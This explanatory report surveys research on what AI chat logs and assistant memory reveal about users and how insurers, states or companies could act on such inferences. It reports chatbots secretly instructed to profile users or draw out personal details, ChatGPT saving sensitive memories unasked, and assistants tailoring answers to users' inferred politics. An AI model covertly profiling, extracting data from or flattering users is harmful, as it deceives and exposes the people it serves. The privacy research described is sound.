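# Predicting people from their AI chat logs, and what states and companies could do with it

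## How could a record of conversations give someone power over the person who wrote it?

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them about a rash, a tax letter, a job application or a failing marriage, and the companies that run them keep much of what both sides write. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied what digital traces reveal about people for more than a decade, at first mostly with Facebook likes, posts and search histories. The subject became a public scandal in 2018 through Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that built personality profiles of American voters from Facebook data. Chat records are a richer source and raise the same questions again. Can someone who holds them work out what a person believes, where that person is vulnerable and what they will do next, and does knowing this give the holder any power?

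Many people have such a record. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, counts 1.2 billion weekly users in total, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two figures shouldn't be added together, because many people use both products and a monthly count includes occasional users whom a weekly count misses.

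### What a conversation log holds

A conversation log is the stored record of what a user and an assistant wrote to each other, with dates and account data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what OpenAI provides when a ChatGPT user asks for a copy: the messages and replies, the time of each, the model that produced each reply, a list of the conversations the user shared, and the replies the user rated. The log also includes files and pictures the user uploaded. The account data usually include an email address and, for paying customers, billing details. Even the times can be informative, since someone who writes at four in the morning for three months probably works nights, sleeps badly or has a baby.

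Many assistants also have a memory, a feature that carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next. Dash and colleagues collected 2,050 memory entries from volunteers' ChatGPT accounts and found that ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without being asked. Another OpenAI model labeled 52% of the entries as containing psychological information, and one of these recorded a fear of failure over major career decisions. In an entry like that, ChatGPT has already interpreted the user's messages, so a stranger can read the result in seconds instead of going through a year of conversations. The entries can also be wrong, as the researchers judged that 16% of them did not rest directly on what the user had written.

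A chat log is longer than a search history. In the chats analysed in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), nearly 80% of users' messages had more than 20 terms, while search engine queries typically have two to four. The 310 ChatGPT users in the data had 143,730 conversations, or about 460 each, with more than 2,200 exchanges per person. Most of these users came from an earlier collection that accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, so the typical account surely contains less.

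Chat logs are revealing more because people explain themselves in them than because the logs are long. Someone who types "notice period lease" into a search engine leaves a later reader guessing why. If she asks an assistant instead, she may add that she wants to be out of the flat before her partner gets back from a work trip in May, and the reader does not have to guess why she asked. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in about a third of the messages in ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Social media posts also come in full sentences, but people write them for an audience and tend to leave out what does not suit it, such as the first draft of a resignation letter.

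An assistant can also ask questions, so whoever controls it can, in principle, seek out details that a file of old search queries would lack because the user never happened to type them. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots built to draw personal details out of the people who talked to them. The chatbot that ran on the largest of three language models obtained significantly more than those on the two smaller ones.

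A chat log has limits as a source of information about its user. Zaman and Garimella compared the ChatGPT, Google Search and YouTube histories of the same 212 people in India and found that no single source was best for every attribute they tried to infer. The "I" in a log is also not always the user, because people paste in riddles and homework, write fiction, and ask questions on behalf of a friend or a parent.

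### From record to action

A record of conversations can give someone power over the person who wrote it in four steps. Someone holds the record, infers something the person did not state, uses that inference to predict what the person will do or what will happen to them, and acts on the prediction. They can act through influence or selection. Influence means using what the person sees or hears to change what they think or do. Selection means using the prediction to single the person out for a decision, such as a price, a refusal, a police visit or an arrest.

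Ines, an invented user, is 41 and runs the night shift at a parcel depot. For two months she has asked an assistant about trembling hands, how fast Parkinson's disease progresses and the cost of home care. The patient is her father, but she mentioned this only once, in a conversation about something else. A program that compiles a profile of her (a set of stated and inferred facts, kept for later use) misses the remark and lists her as probably having early Parkinson's. It then predicts that she will have to stop working within ten years.

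Suppose a private clinic pays to reach people with this profile, and Ines starts to see messages about an expensive treatment, worded for an anxious reader. This kind of influence works only if she notices the messages, believes them and spends the money. They are written for patients and she is not one, so she will most likely ignore them, and the clinic will have wasted a few cents. She might pass them on to her father or begin to worry about her own hands, but an error in the profile mostly hurts whoever relies on it.

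Suppose an insurer obtains the same profile and uses it to refuse Ines cover against being unable to work. This doesn't require changing her opinions or habits, and she may never learn that the profile existed. If the prediction is wrong, she is the one harmed. The error is also unlikely to be discovered, because the insurer never sees the healthy years in which she would have paid premiums and claimed nothing. A government office could use a profile in the same way to refuse someone a driving licence or a visa.

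Selection does not always require inference or prediction. If Ines had told the assistant that she took part in an illegal strike, an official could select her just by reading the log.

Influence requires a channel to the person, which the company that runs an assistant has by default. Selection requires authority over something the person wants or fears to lose. States have a great deal of this authority, and insurers, lenders and employers have it too. Evidence about persuasion can settle only the question of influence, because selection doesn't depend on persuading anyone. Ines would still get her refusal letter even if every attempt to sway people by their profiles failed.

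### A trait, a belief, an act and a changed act

Claims about what chat logs make possible often slide between four achievements that need separate evidence.

A trait is a way someone tends to behave across many situations. Ines, for example, might be conscientious. Psychologists usually measure traits with the Big Five, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Traits don't determine most opinions. Conscientious people are on both sides of nearly every dispute, so learning what Ines believes about her union's leadership requires other information. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) further distinguishes beliefs (what a person holds true) from values (what they find important) and preferences (what they choose over something else).

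Predicting what someone will do is harder still, because circumstances can intervene. Ines may be firmly against a strike and still miss the ballot because her father fell that morning. A model can easily infer an act from a feeling, as an example from Yun and colleagues shows. After twenty people had chatted with a bot for a month, the researchers had a model answer new messages as each participant would. In one case the model wrote that the person had complained of being bored at work on election day, and concluded from this and similar remarks that the person had not voted. The guess may have been right, but the complaint is hardly evidence for it, since plenty of people with boring jobs vote before or after work.

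A chat log can't show by itself what would change a person's behavior. To say that a message made Ines vote yes, one has to know how she would have voted without it, and the log only records what happened after she saw it. Researchers get around this by showing the message to a random half of a group and comparing the halves, which gives the average effect on the group but not the effect on Ines. Being able to predict an act also doesn't give someone the power to change it. A pharmacist can predict almost perfectly that a customer on insulin will be back next month, but can't stop the customer from needing more. It is also possible to influence people without knowing anything about them individually, as when a shop changes where thousands of people buy their groceries by offering free parking.

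People's impression that an AI understands them is a poor guide to how well it can predict them. In a study by Yun and colleagues, 13 of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values. But the model's predictions of their answers to a standard values questionnaire agreed only moderately with their actual answers, and it systematically overestimated how much they cared about independence and underestimated how much they cared about tradition.

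### How to read the accuracy figures

Any accuracy figure should be compared with a baseline, the accuracy someone would reach without the person's data, for example by always guessing the most common answer. The baseline depends on the base rate, or how common the trait or act is in the whole population. If 95% of customers repay their loans, a program that always predicts repayment is right 95% of the time but cannot identify who will default.

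Studies that sort people into categories often report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of people given a label who fit it, and recall is the share of people who fit a label who are given it. With P for precision and R for recall, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Zaman and Garimella had a language model guess the gender of 1,057 users after removing the messages in which users explicitly described themselves. For women, precision was 0.76 but recall was only 0.50, which gives an F1 of about 0.6. The average F1 for women and men, weighted by the number of each, was 0.76.

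The model's F1 score was 0.76, against a baseline of 0.52. The recall figures imply that it was right about roughly 76% of users. Always answering "man" would have been right about 66% of them, because that was the share of men, but it would have had a low F1 score because it finds no women. Both comparisons are correct, but a reader who sees only the F1 scores will tend to overestimate how many more people the model got right.

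For things that come in degrees, such as extraversion, researchers report a correlation, r, which expresses how closely two measures move together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Most people have no feeling for what an r of 0.3 amounts to. One way to get it is to ask how often the prediction puts someone on the right side of the median, that is, in the correct half of the population. When both measures follow the normal bell curve, the chance is

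1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula has a short geometrical proof. We first scale the prediction X and the true score Y so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then Y = rX + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is noise unrelated to X. Plotted with X on one axis and Z on the other, the population forms a round cloud in which every direction from the centre is equally likely. The line X = 0 separates low predictions from high ones, and the line Y = 0 does the same for true scores. These lines cross at an angle of arccos(r). Prediction and truth disagree only in two opposite wedges between the lines, which make up a share arccos(r)/π of the circle. They agree in the remaining share, 1 − arccos(r)/π, which equals the expression above.

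| Correlation (r) | Chance of the correct half |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

A prediction that correlates at 0.3 with people's actual scores correctly places about 60% of them in the upper or lower half, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This is weak evidence about any one person, but it is more useful to someone who can choose whom to act on. Among the tenth of people with the highest predicted scores, about 71% really are in the upper half.

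But when an event is rare, a prediction can be wrong about most of the people it flags, as in the insurer's case. Suppose one applicant in a hundred will ever have to stop work and claim, and the profile flags 80% of those people but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 applicants, 100 will claim, and the profile flags 80 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 who never will. Only 7.5% of the 1,070 people flagged would have claimed, so the prediction is wrong about more than nine in ten of them, including Ines. The insurer can still profit from it because the flagged group claims at more than seven times the ordinary rate. That may be reason enough to refuse all of them.

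## What do chat histories reveal about personality, background, beliefs and vulnerabilities?

A language model can usually tell from a conversation log which country the user lives in, and often the user's gender. Age and politics are harder to infer, and personality barely shows unless the assistant asks questions that bring it out. But much of what a log reveals is information the user states outright.

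### What users state outright

About a third of the 1.24 million messages Zaman and Garimella studied contained personal information, and they had a language model sort these into twenty categories. A quarter were about work or education, 19% about habits and lifestyle, 12% about mood and state of mind, 6% about money and 4% about physical health. Only 1.5% mentioned the user's age, 0.3% the user's gender and about 0.1% a sexual orientation. Users kept disclosing personal information at a similar rate over time; on average, 52% of disclosures came in the first half of a user's history.

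The true share of personal messages may be lower than a third, because the researchers instructed the model to treat whatever a user asked about as the user's own situation unless the message clearly indicated otherwise. Under that rule, the model would have treated the trembling hands Ines asked about as her own symptom. The same assumption is tempting for anyone who builds profiles, because most people do ask mainly about themselves.

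*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found health information in 21% of 179,057 conversations from the same 1,057 users. Much of it is harmless. In nearly two thirds of the conversations with health information, users either gave an age, gender or job as background to a health question or discussed things like diet, exercise and sleep. Another 16% described symptoms. About 8%, or some 3,100, dealt with mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections or drug use, an average of three per user, though surely very unevenly spread. In 632 conversations, users included a patient number or similar identifier. A language model did the sorting here too, and two people who checked 200 of its labels accepted 94%.

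The users in both studies were paid volunteers from Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Someone who has asked an assistant about an affair or a crime is less likely to sell that conversation to researchers, and can delete it before exporting the rest. Donated logs therefore probably understate what the companies hold on the most sensitive subjects. The volunteers were also young (77% were under 35), and the researchers think they were more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than most people in their countries.

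### Country, gender and age

Zaman and Garimella tested what chat logs reveal once stated personal details are removed. Software had already replaced names, places and phone numbers with placeholders when the volunteers handed in their data. The researchers then used Llama 3.3, a Meta language model that anyone can download, to find and remove messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They gave the remaining messages to the same model and had it guess each user's country, gender and age bracket.

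| Attribute | Users guessed correctly | Correct if always guessing the commonest answer | F1 score | Baseline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 76% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age (four brackets) | 52% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Country was the easiest to predict, partly because Brazilians write in Portuguese, which people in India, Nigeria and Pakistan rarely use. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical program on word frequencies, topics and writing style. It did much worse than Llama on country, with an F1 of 0.52, but almost as well on age, with 0.48. So Llama's general knowledge of the world helped a great deal in predicting country but very little in predicting age.

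A short chat log is often enough to guess someone's gender. From the first 5% of each history, about 20 messages for the median user, the model guessed gender correctly for 73% of users. With the full history, this rose only to 76%. Accuracy for country rose more, from 59% to 81%.

Redaction of this kind does not stop inference. Companies and researchers who share logs often remove names and self-descriptions and assume the rest is safe, yet an ordinary model could still infer basic facts about most of the users. We don't know how much the redaction helped, because the researchers made predictions only from redacted histories. Llama may also have missed some self-descriptions when filtering the logs and then used them in its predictions. Inferring attributes is also different from identifying someone. A reader who knows that an anonymous log belongs to a Brazilian man under 25 still has millions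 of candidates.

Accuracy varied widely between groups. The model mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, but only 56 of the 697 men for women. It identified the right country for 95% of Indians but only 53% of Pakistanis. It placed 190 users in the wrong country, and for 113 of them it guessed the United States or Britain. It chose the right age bracket for about a third of users aged 35 to 44, like Ines, and for none of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

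Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the explanations the model gave for its guesses and found four stereotypes. The model treated technical topics as a sign that the user was male, technical skill as a sign of living in the West, fluent English as a sign of being American, and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. A language model's explanation doesn't always match what led to its answer, but this model's wrong guesses fit the stereotypes well.

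These errors matter to anyone selected on the basis of a guess. If the model mistakes a Pakistani programmer for an American, her nationality stays private, in a sense, but a shop that sets prices by inferred country will charge her the American price.

Llama 3.3 came out in 2024, and newer models would probably do better. Before the main study, the researchers tested four models of different sizes on 100 guesses per attribute. Between the smallest and largest models, accuracy rose from 68% to 83% for country, from 62% to 76% for gender and from 38% to 51% for age. With only 100 guesses, each figure could easily be off by eight or nine points, but accuracy on all three attributes rose with each increase in model size. Any model would still make some errors. If most people who ask about Linux are men, guessing "man" for all of them gives the highest accuracy but is wrong for every woman in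 the group.

### Religion and politics

When Zaman and Garimella compared ChatGPT logs with Google and YouTube histories, they also used the model to predict the 212 Indian volunteers' religion, education, income and preferred party in the 2024 general election. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Attribute | ChatGPT | YouTube searches | Google searches | YouTube videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
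| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Party preference | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

ChatGPT logs were the best source for predicting age, education and party preference. Searches were better for predicting religion, since people look up prayers and rituals by name. The differences between sources in predicting gender are too small to be meaningful in a sample of 212 people.

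Whether these scores are good depends on the baselines, which one can work out for any mix of answers. Suppose a share p of the group has the commonest answer and a program always gives that answer. Its precision is then p and its recall is 1, so its F1 for that answer is 2p/(1 + p). Every other answer gets an F1 of 0. Weighting by the size of each group gives an overall score of

2p²/(1 + p)

In the 2011 census, about 80% of Indians were Hindu. If the same was true of the volunteers, always answering "Hindu" would score 0.71, the same as the model scored with the ChatGPT logs. The logs may therefore have revealed almost nothing about the volunteers' religion.

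The score for party preference, 0.52, is by contrast probably better than it looks. There were three possible answers (the ruling party, the main opposition party and any other party). A program that always named the same party would score 0.52 only if about 66% of the volunteers preferred that party, and the ruling party won about 37% of the national vote in 2024. Unless the volunteers were very unusual, the logs contained some information about how people vote, though far too little to rely on for any one person.

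Inferring someone's politics is much easier when they state their views. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users made four statements that revealed a political identity. The script then asked the assistant to place the user on a political scale from 0 to 10. On the three topics for which the researchers had written five identities, every assistant they tested put the users in the right order.

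Real users make such remarks much less often than scripted ones. In the logs that Zaman and Garimella collected, political views turned up in about one message in 200, or roughly five messages per person. Even a question about a political topic is weak evidence of a user's views, because a student may ask about abortion law for an essay. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore scores a user's ideology only from messages in which the user takes a position. This reduces mistakes but leaves many people without a score, so a campaign that wants to sort everyone on its list has a reason to count questions too.

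ChatGPT can infer a user's politics and adjust its answers to match, even when nobody asks it to profile the user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave it statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, through its memory and the settings where users describe themselves. When the researchers then asked eight questions about other subjects, ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the politics it had inferred. The users were invented and had clear-cut views, so the effect is probably weaker for real people with mixed opinions.

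### Personality

In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) provide the most direct evidence on personality. They collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained a language model, RoBERTa-base, to sort people into three classes on each of the Big Five traits. The model dates from 2019 and is very small by today's standards. It did better than random guessing in several cases, but not all.

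Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, describes a study in which a model predicted the personality traits of users in the United States and Britain from their chat histories. Its highest accuracy for any trait was 61%. The model was best at predicting agreeableness and emotional stability, worst at conscientiousness, and did better with more of a person's history. The researchers considered the risk to any one person small but saw a serious risk of manipulation on a large scale.

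The topic of a chat also affects how accurately a model predicts personality. Cögendez and colleagues found that conversations about relationships and personal reflection raised accuracy for extraversion by 44% relative to the baseline. This must mean that accuracy was 1.44 times the baseline, because with three classes the baseline is at least 33%, and adding 44 percentage points would exceed the study's maximum accuracy of 61%. If the baseline was 33%, the model was right about 48% of the time. Even at the 61% maximum, it would have misclassified 39% of people on these chats.

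An earlier experiment shows how much inferring personality from chats depends on what the assistant asks. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages each with a GPT-4 chatbot. One version had secret instructions to assess the user's Big Five traits without making the chat feel like an assessment. Another was told to get to know the user, and a third was told simply to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then estimated each person's traits from the transcript, and the researchers compared the estimates with the results of a 60-item questionnaire.

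The average correlation was 0.44 for the chatbot that secretly assessed people, 0.22 for the one that got to know them and 0.12 for the plain assistant. Correlations of that size would place a person in the correct half of the population 65%, 57% and 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The plain assistant did worse than earlier work with Facebook posts, which reached correlations of about 0.3, probably because people reveal little of their character in practical requests such as asking for a packing list.

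The participants found the secret assessment no less natural or pleasant than the friendly chat. A company that runs an assistant could therefore learn much more about its users' personalities by changing the assistant's instructions, and the users would probably not notice. An insurer or a police force that obtains an old log can't go back and ask the questions.

Real logs are much longer than 15 messages, but it isn't clear how much the extra length helps. The result from Cögendez and colleagues suggests that it does help. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), one model's correlations rose when it had 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) of an interview instead of 100, but did not rise further when it had the whole interview.

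For that study, researchers collected 555 interviews in which people talked to human interviewers about recent emotional and social experiences. They tested three language models on the 518 people with complete questionnaires. The highest correlation between a model's scores and the questionnaire scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any of the other four traits. The models also overrated people, in the worst cases putting nearly 300 too many in the top band for agreeableness or conscientiousness. One model gave almost the same scores when the researchers repeated the test, so a model's consistency doesn't show that its scores are accurate.

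*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher correlations, from 0.38 to 0.58. A chatbot held 20 short conversations with each participant, each starting with a question meant to bring out one trait, such as how the person had handled a recent mistake. This fits the finding that asking people questions matters. But only 33 people took part, so a measured correlation of 0.46 is compatible with a true one between about 0.14 and 0.69.

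| Source of the text | Correlation (r) | Chance of the correct half |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant (Peters and colleagues) | 0.12 | 54% |
| Chatbot getting to know the user (Peters and colleagues) | 0.22 | 57% |
| Interview, best trait (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.25 | 58% |
| Chatbot secretly assessing the user (Peters and colleagues) | 0.44 | 65% |
| Chats designed to reveal traits (Matšenas and colleagues) | 0.38 to 0.58 | 62% to 70% |

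All these figures compare predictions with questionnaire scores, and noise in a questionnaire lowers any correlation with it. If R is the questionnaire's reliability (the share of the variation in its scores that isn't noise), the measured correlation equals the correlation with the noise-free score times √R. Zhu and colleagues used a questionnaire with only two questions per trait. If its reliability was as low as 0.5, their best correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a correlation of 0.25/√0.5, or about 0.35, with the noise-free score. That is still weak, so noise can't be the main reason for the poor results.

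These studies check their predictions against questionnaires, which record how people see themselves, and people can be wrong about themselves. A man may describe himself as well organized but ask his AI assistant every month to help him apologize for a missed deadline. If a model rates him as disorganized, the studies count that as an error, although the model's rating may be more accurate than his own. Asking people whether a profile fits them doesn't help much. Participants in the study by Matšenas and colleagues gave the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's the same average accuracy rating, about 4 out of 5, even though the two often disagreed. Comparing the predictions with what people do would be a better test.

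### Distress, loneliness, debt and addiction

An assistant's memory can explicitly list a person's weaknesses, so someone who wants to exploit them may not need to infer them. Among the ChatGPT memory entries that Dash and colleagues collected, one recorded that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. Another recorded that marijuana helped the user slow down, and a third that the user relied on ChatGPT for advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. About 35% of the participants had health information in their ChatGPT memory, although OpenAI's policy was not to save such details unless the user asked. Zaman and Hoque describe an entry about a user's treatment for opioid addiction, with identifying details changed.

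Memory can also make a temporary problem look permanent. In another example, a user asked about a current illness, and ChatGPT saved an entry saying that the user has a persistent dry cough and a low fever in the evenings. The user presumably recovered, but someone reading the entry later couldn't tell.

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a model can infer about mental health from a single conversation. To avoid exposing real patients, the researchers made up 240 conversations. They took profiles from a large American health survey and had one language model play a person with each profile, talking to a chatbot about a difficult time. They told this model to keep personal information private by default. GPT-5.4, a much newer model than those in the studies of real logs, then read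 each conversation and tried to infer 21 facts contained in the person's profile.

On average it got 6.9 of the 21 right with its first guess, and 8.5 with three guesses. In the most revealing of the 240 conversations, it got 11 right with the first guess and 15 with three. It worked out that the user was a 43-year-old woman in a medical job who lived with her child, suffered from anxiety and depression, and had been in counseling during the past year but no longer was.

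When the model named a mental health condition, it was right 95% of the time. But the researchers had deliberately chosen two thirds of the profiles for moderate or serious distress, so guessing depression or anxiety without reading anything would often have been correct too. The result for the level of distress is easier to judge. The profiles were split evenly among three levels, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the model's first guess was right 65% of the time. The simulated users with serious distress revealed no more about themselves than those with little.

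These invented conversations probably reveal more about mental health than real ones do. Wang and colleagues compared them with transcripts of real counseling sessions and found that people mentioned about nine of the 21 facts in both. But the severity of a person's depression came up in 86% of the invented conversations and only 27% of the real ones, while age came up in 47% of the invented conversations and 88% of the real ones. A model playing a distressed person talks mostly about distress, while real people also mention their children, jobs and the year they left school.

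Loneliness and income were harder to infer. The closest of the 21 facts to loneliness was how often the person received social or emotional support, and the model's first guess was right only 40% of the time. The model guessed income, measured against the poverty line, in just eight of the 240 conversations and was right in three of them. Income was also among the hardest things to infer from the Indian volunteers' real logs.

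Even an accurate guess about income wouldn't reveal debt, since people with good salaries can owe a lot. Users are more likely to reveal debt directly, for example by pasting in a letter from a collection agency and asking how to reply. Money came up in about 2% of the messages that Zaman and Garimella examined. At that rate, a typical user with several hundred messages has eight or nine chances to mention a debt. Users may also reveal addiction directly, since people who ask how to stop gambling or drinking have already disclosed most of what a profile would contain.

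The companies that run assistants also have a good reason to look for vulnerable users. They use automatic classifiers to find people in crisis and to estimate which users are minors. Missing a suicidal user can lead to a death, while a false alarm means that someone sees a helpline number they didn't need, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in crisis, and a classifier detects 90% of users in crisis but also flags 1% of everyone else. About eleven of every twelve people it flags are then not in crisis. That error rate is reasonable when the flags are used to offer help. But if they stay in the users' records and an insurer or an employer later obtains them, those eleven people will wrongly appear to be suicidal.

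## Can a chat history predict what someone will do?

No published study appears to have used people's ordinary conversations with an AI assistant to predict whether they would later buy something, vote, quit a job or harm themselves. The closest studies suggest that chat logs help most in predicting acts the person is already discussing. If a log suggests that someone will do something rare, that prediction will usually be wrong.

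Predictions from chat logs are hard to test because a log seldom shows what the person did next. In an example from *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), a user asks for an inexpensive hotel near an opera house, then objects that the assistant's suggestion is too expensive. The log doesn't show whether the user booked it anyway. Researchers need a second record of what the same person did. A company that runs both an assistant and a shop has both records but little reason to publish what it learns from them, so companies may be making such predictions despite the lack of published ones.

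Research on self-harm has the same gap. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) matched donated chat histories with users' answers to a depression questionnaire. This can show whether a log reflects how users feel now, but not what they will do later. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research agenda for clinicians, lists studies that follow young chatbot users over time as work still to be done.

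### From a recommendation to a shop

The closest evidence on what people actually do comes from shopping. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) studied people who had agreed to let a company record the web pages they visited and their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and three other assistants. Iannelli and Ai looked for answers that named a specific product at one of twenty large online retailers, and checked whether the user opened that product's page within a day. Among people who had not visited the store in the past week, users opened the page after 2.07 of every 100 such answers. In comparable earlier weeks, the same people's rate was 0.02.

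That is a hundredfold increase, but anyone who predicted a visit after every such answer would be wrong 98% of the time. The log was much better for predicting which products people would view if they shopped at all. On days when these users opened a product page at the store, they viewed a product from their own answer 44% of the time. When the researchers substituted a similar answer that someone else had received, the figure was 1.5%.

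Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a marketing software company. They measured visits, not purchases. They calculated average rates and didn't try to predict which users would follow a recommendation, so a model that read each person's whole history might do better. The assistant probably caused many of these visits by naming the product, in which case the log predicts them partly because it contains their cause.

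A follow-through rate of 2% per answer is compatible with a much higher share of people having ever acted on a chatbot's advice. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of leading to a visit, someone who received 35 answers would have about an even chance of making at least one visit. In a Semrush survey cited in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, 57.5% of Americans who use AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation.

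*Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares chats with actual bookings on Ctrip, a Chinese travel site with a built-in assistant. Questions about hotels tended to precede hotel orders, and questions about attractions tended to precede holiday packages. When people used the assistant but never searched for a hotel, 18% of their planning episodes ended in an order, compared with 43% when they went back and forth between the assistant and the search box. The back-and-forth episodes were also much longer, so part of the difference is that serious buyers do more of everything. Still, a company that can see searches and clicks as well as chats has a much better idea of who is about to book.

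### What people say they will do

Unlike a list of clicks, a chat log often contains the person's own account of their plans. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how much such statements help with prediction. They used records of 42 students at a Chinese university who had each played six rounds of a game of trust with each of five chatbots. In every round, the student and the chatbot could talk, and then each chose to cooperate or defect. Each got two points if both cooperated and none if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got three points and the other got none. Eight language models then predicted each student's choices.

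The researchers measured accuracy using AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen cooperative round as more likely to be cooperative than a randomly chosen uncooperative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.80 when they saw only the players' earlier choices, 0.70 when they saw only the conversations, and 0.79 when they saw both. Earlier choices therefore predicted cooperation better than conversations did, and adding the conversations brought no measurable improvement.

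The models relied too heavily on what students said they would do. Students broke more than a quarter of their promises to cooperate. Showing the models a round's conversation raised their accuracy from 76% to 95% when the student had kept to a stated choice, but lowered it from 65% to 17% when the student had gone back on one. When students announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, the models put the chance that they would follow through at 69% on average, but the students did so only 40% of the time.

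Zhang and colleagues largely fixed this by giving the models a list of what each student had announced in earlier rounds and what they then did. The average estimate for those new announcements fell to 40%, the same as the actual rate. Ordinary conversation logs rarely contain such a list. If Ines has told her assistant three times that she will hand in her notice on Friday, a model has to work out from her later complaints about the same manager that she never did.

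Unlike most people who confide in an assistant, the students in the game had a reason to mislead someone else, though people may well mislead themselves when they confide. The stakes were also low, and the researchers turned off the models' ability to reason before answering. A stronger model might rely less on what people say, but it would still need evidence about which plans a person tends to carry out.

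### The next thing someone says

In *Before You Say It*, Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn how particular people behave from a long record of what they said. Fourteen people wore a smartwatch that recorded their everyday conversations for 7 to 10 days, producing more than 1,000 hours of data.

A language model searched each person's transcripts for habits and wrote each one as a rule with a situation, a behavior and an exception. For example, the user tends to deflect when an authority figure challenges them, but not when a peer does. The program then counted the occasions that supported each rule (S) and those that contradicted it (C), and used the share S/(S + C) to label the behavior as something the person never, sometimes, often or always does. When a new conversation fitted the situation in a rule, the model received that rule and the conversation so far, and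 predicted what the person would do next.

Each prediction gave the purpose of the person's next remark, such as agreeing, deflecting or asking a question, rather than its wording. GPT-5 compared each prediction with a description of what the person actually said and scored the match from 0 to 1.

| What the model had besides the current conversation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.463 |
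| The person's earlier conversations, unprocessed | 0.502 |
| Rules drawn from the person's earlier conversations | 0.597 |
| Rules drawn from another participant's conversations | 0.460 |

Another person's rules didn't help at all, which is good evidence that the rules captured something individual. Giving the model the old transcripts themselves helped only a little, so a company that stores years of chats would have to process them to get a good model of its users.

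These scores measure how closely one model's description resembles another's, as judged by a third model, so they are not percentages of correct predictions. But human judges agreed with the ranking. Forty of them compared predictions from four methods and put the rule-based one first 43% of the time, when chance would give 25%.

The participants picked out 114 of the rules as habits they wanted to change, and the average score when these applied was 0.858. One participant tended to hold back ideas in front of a supervisor. When asked whether anything in a plan stood out, this person said it looked good, as the rule predicted, while the model without a history had predicted a concrete suggestion. However, the score is high partly because the program had already found these habits recurring in the same people's conversations.

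The method predicts only the next remark, which is far short of forecasting whether someone will resign months from now. That may be enough for a company that wants its sales chatbot to predict whether a customer will give in when pressed. But the watch recorded people talking to their bosses, mothers and friends, while an assistant's log shows only how they talk to an assistant. The nearest equivalent for assistant logs is predicting what the user will ask next, which *OnePred* (2026) attempts so that a system can start preparing the answer early.

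### Simulated people

The best-known results on predicting individuals come from simulations, in which a language model reads a lot about someone and answers questions as that person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and did so again two weeks later.

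This study's 85% accuracy figure is normalized, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers divided the simulation's accuracy by how accurately participants reproduced their own answers after two weeks. However, people often cite the study, as Matšenas and colleagues do, as showing that an interview lets a model predict someone's answers with 85% accuracy.

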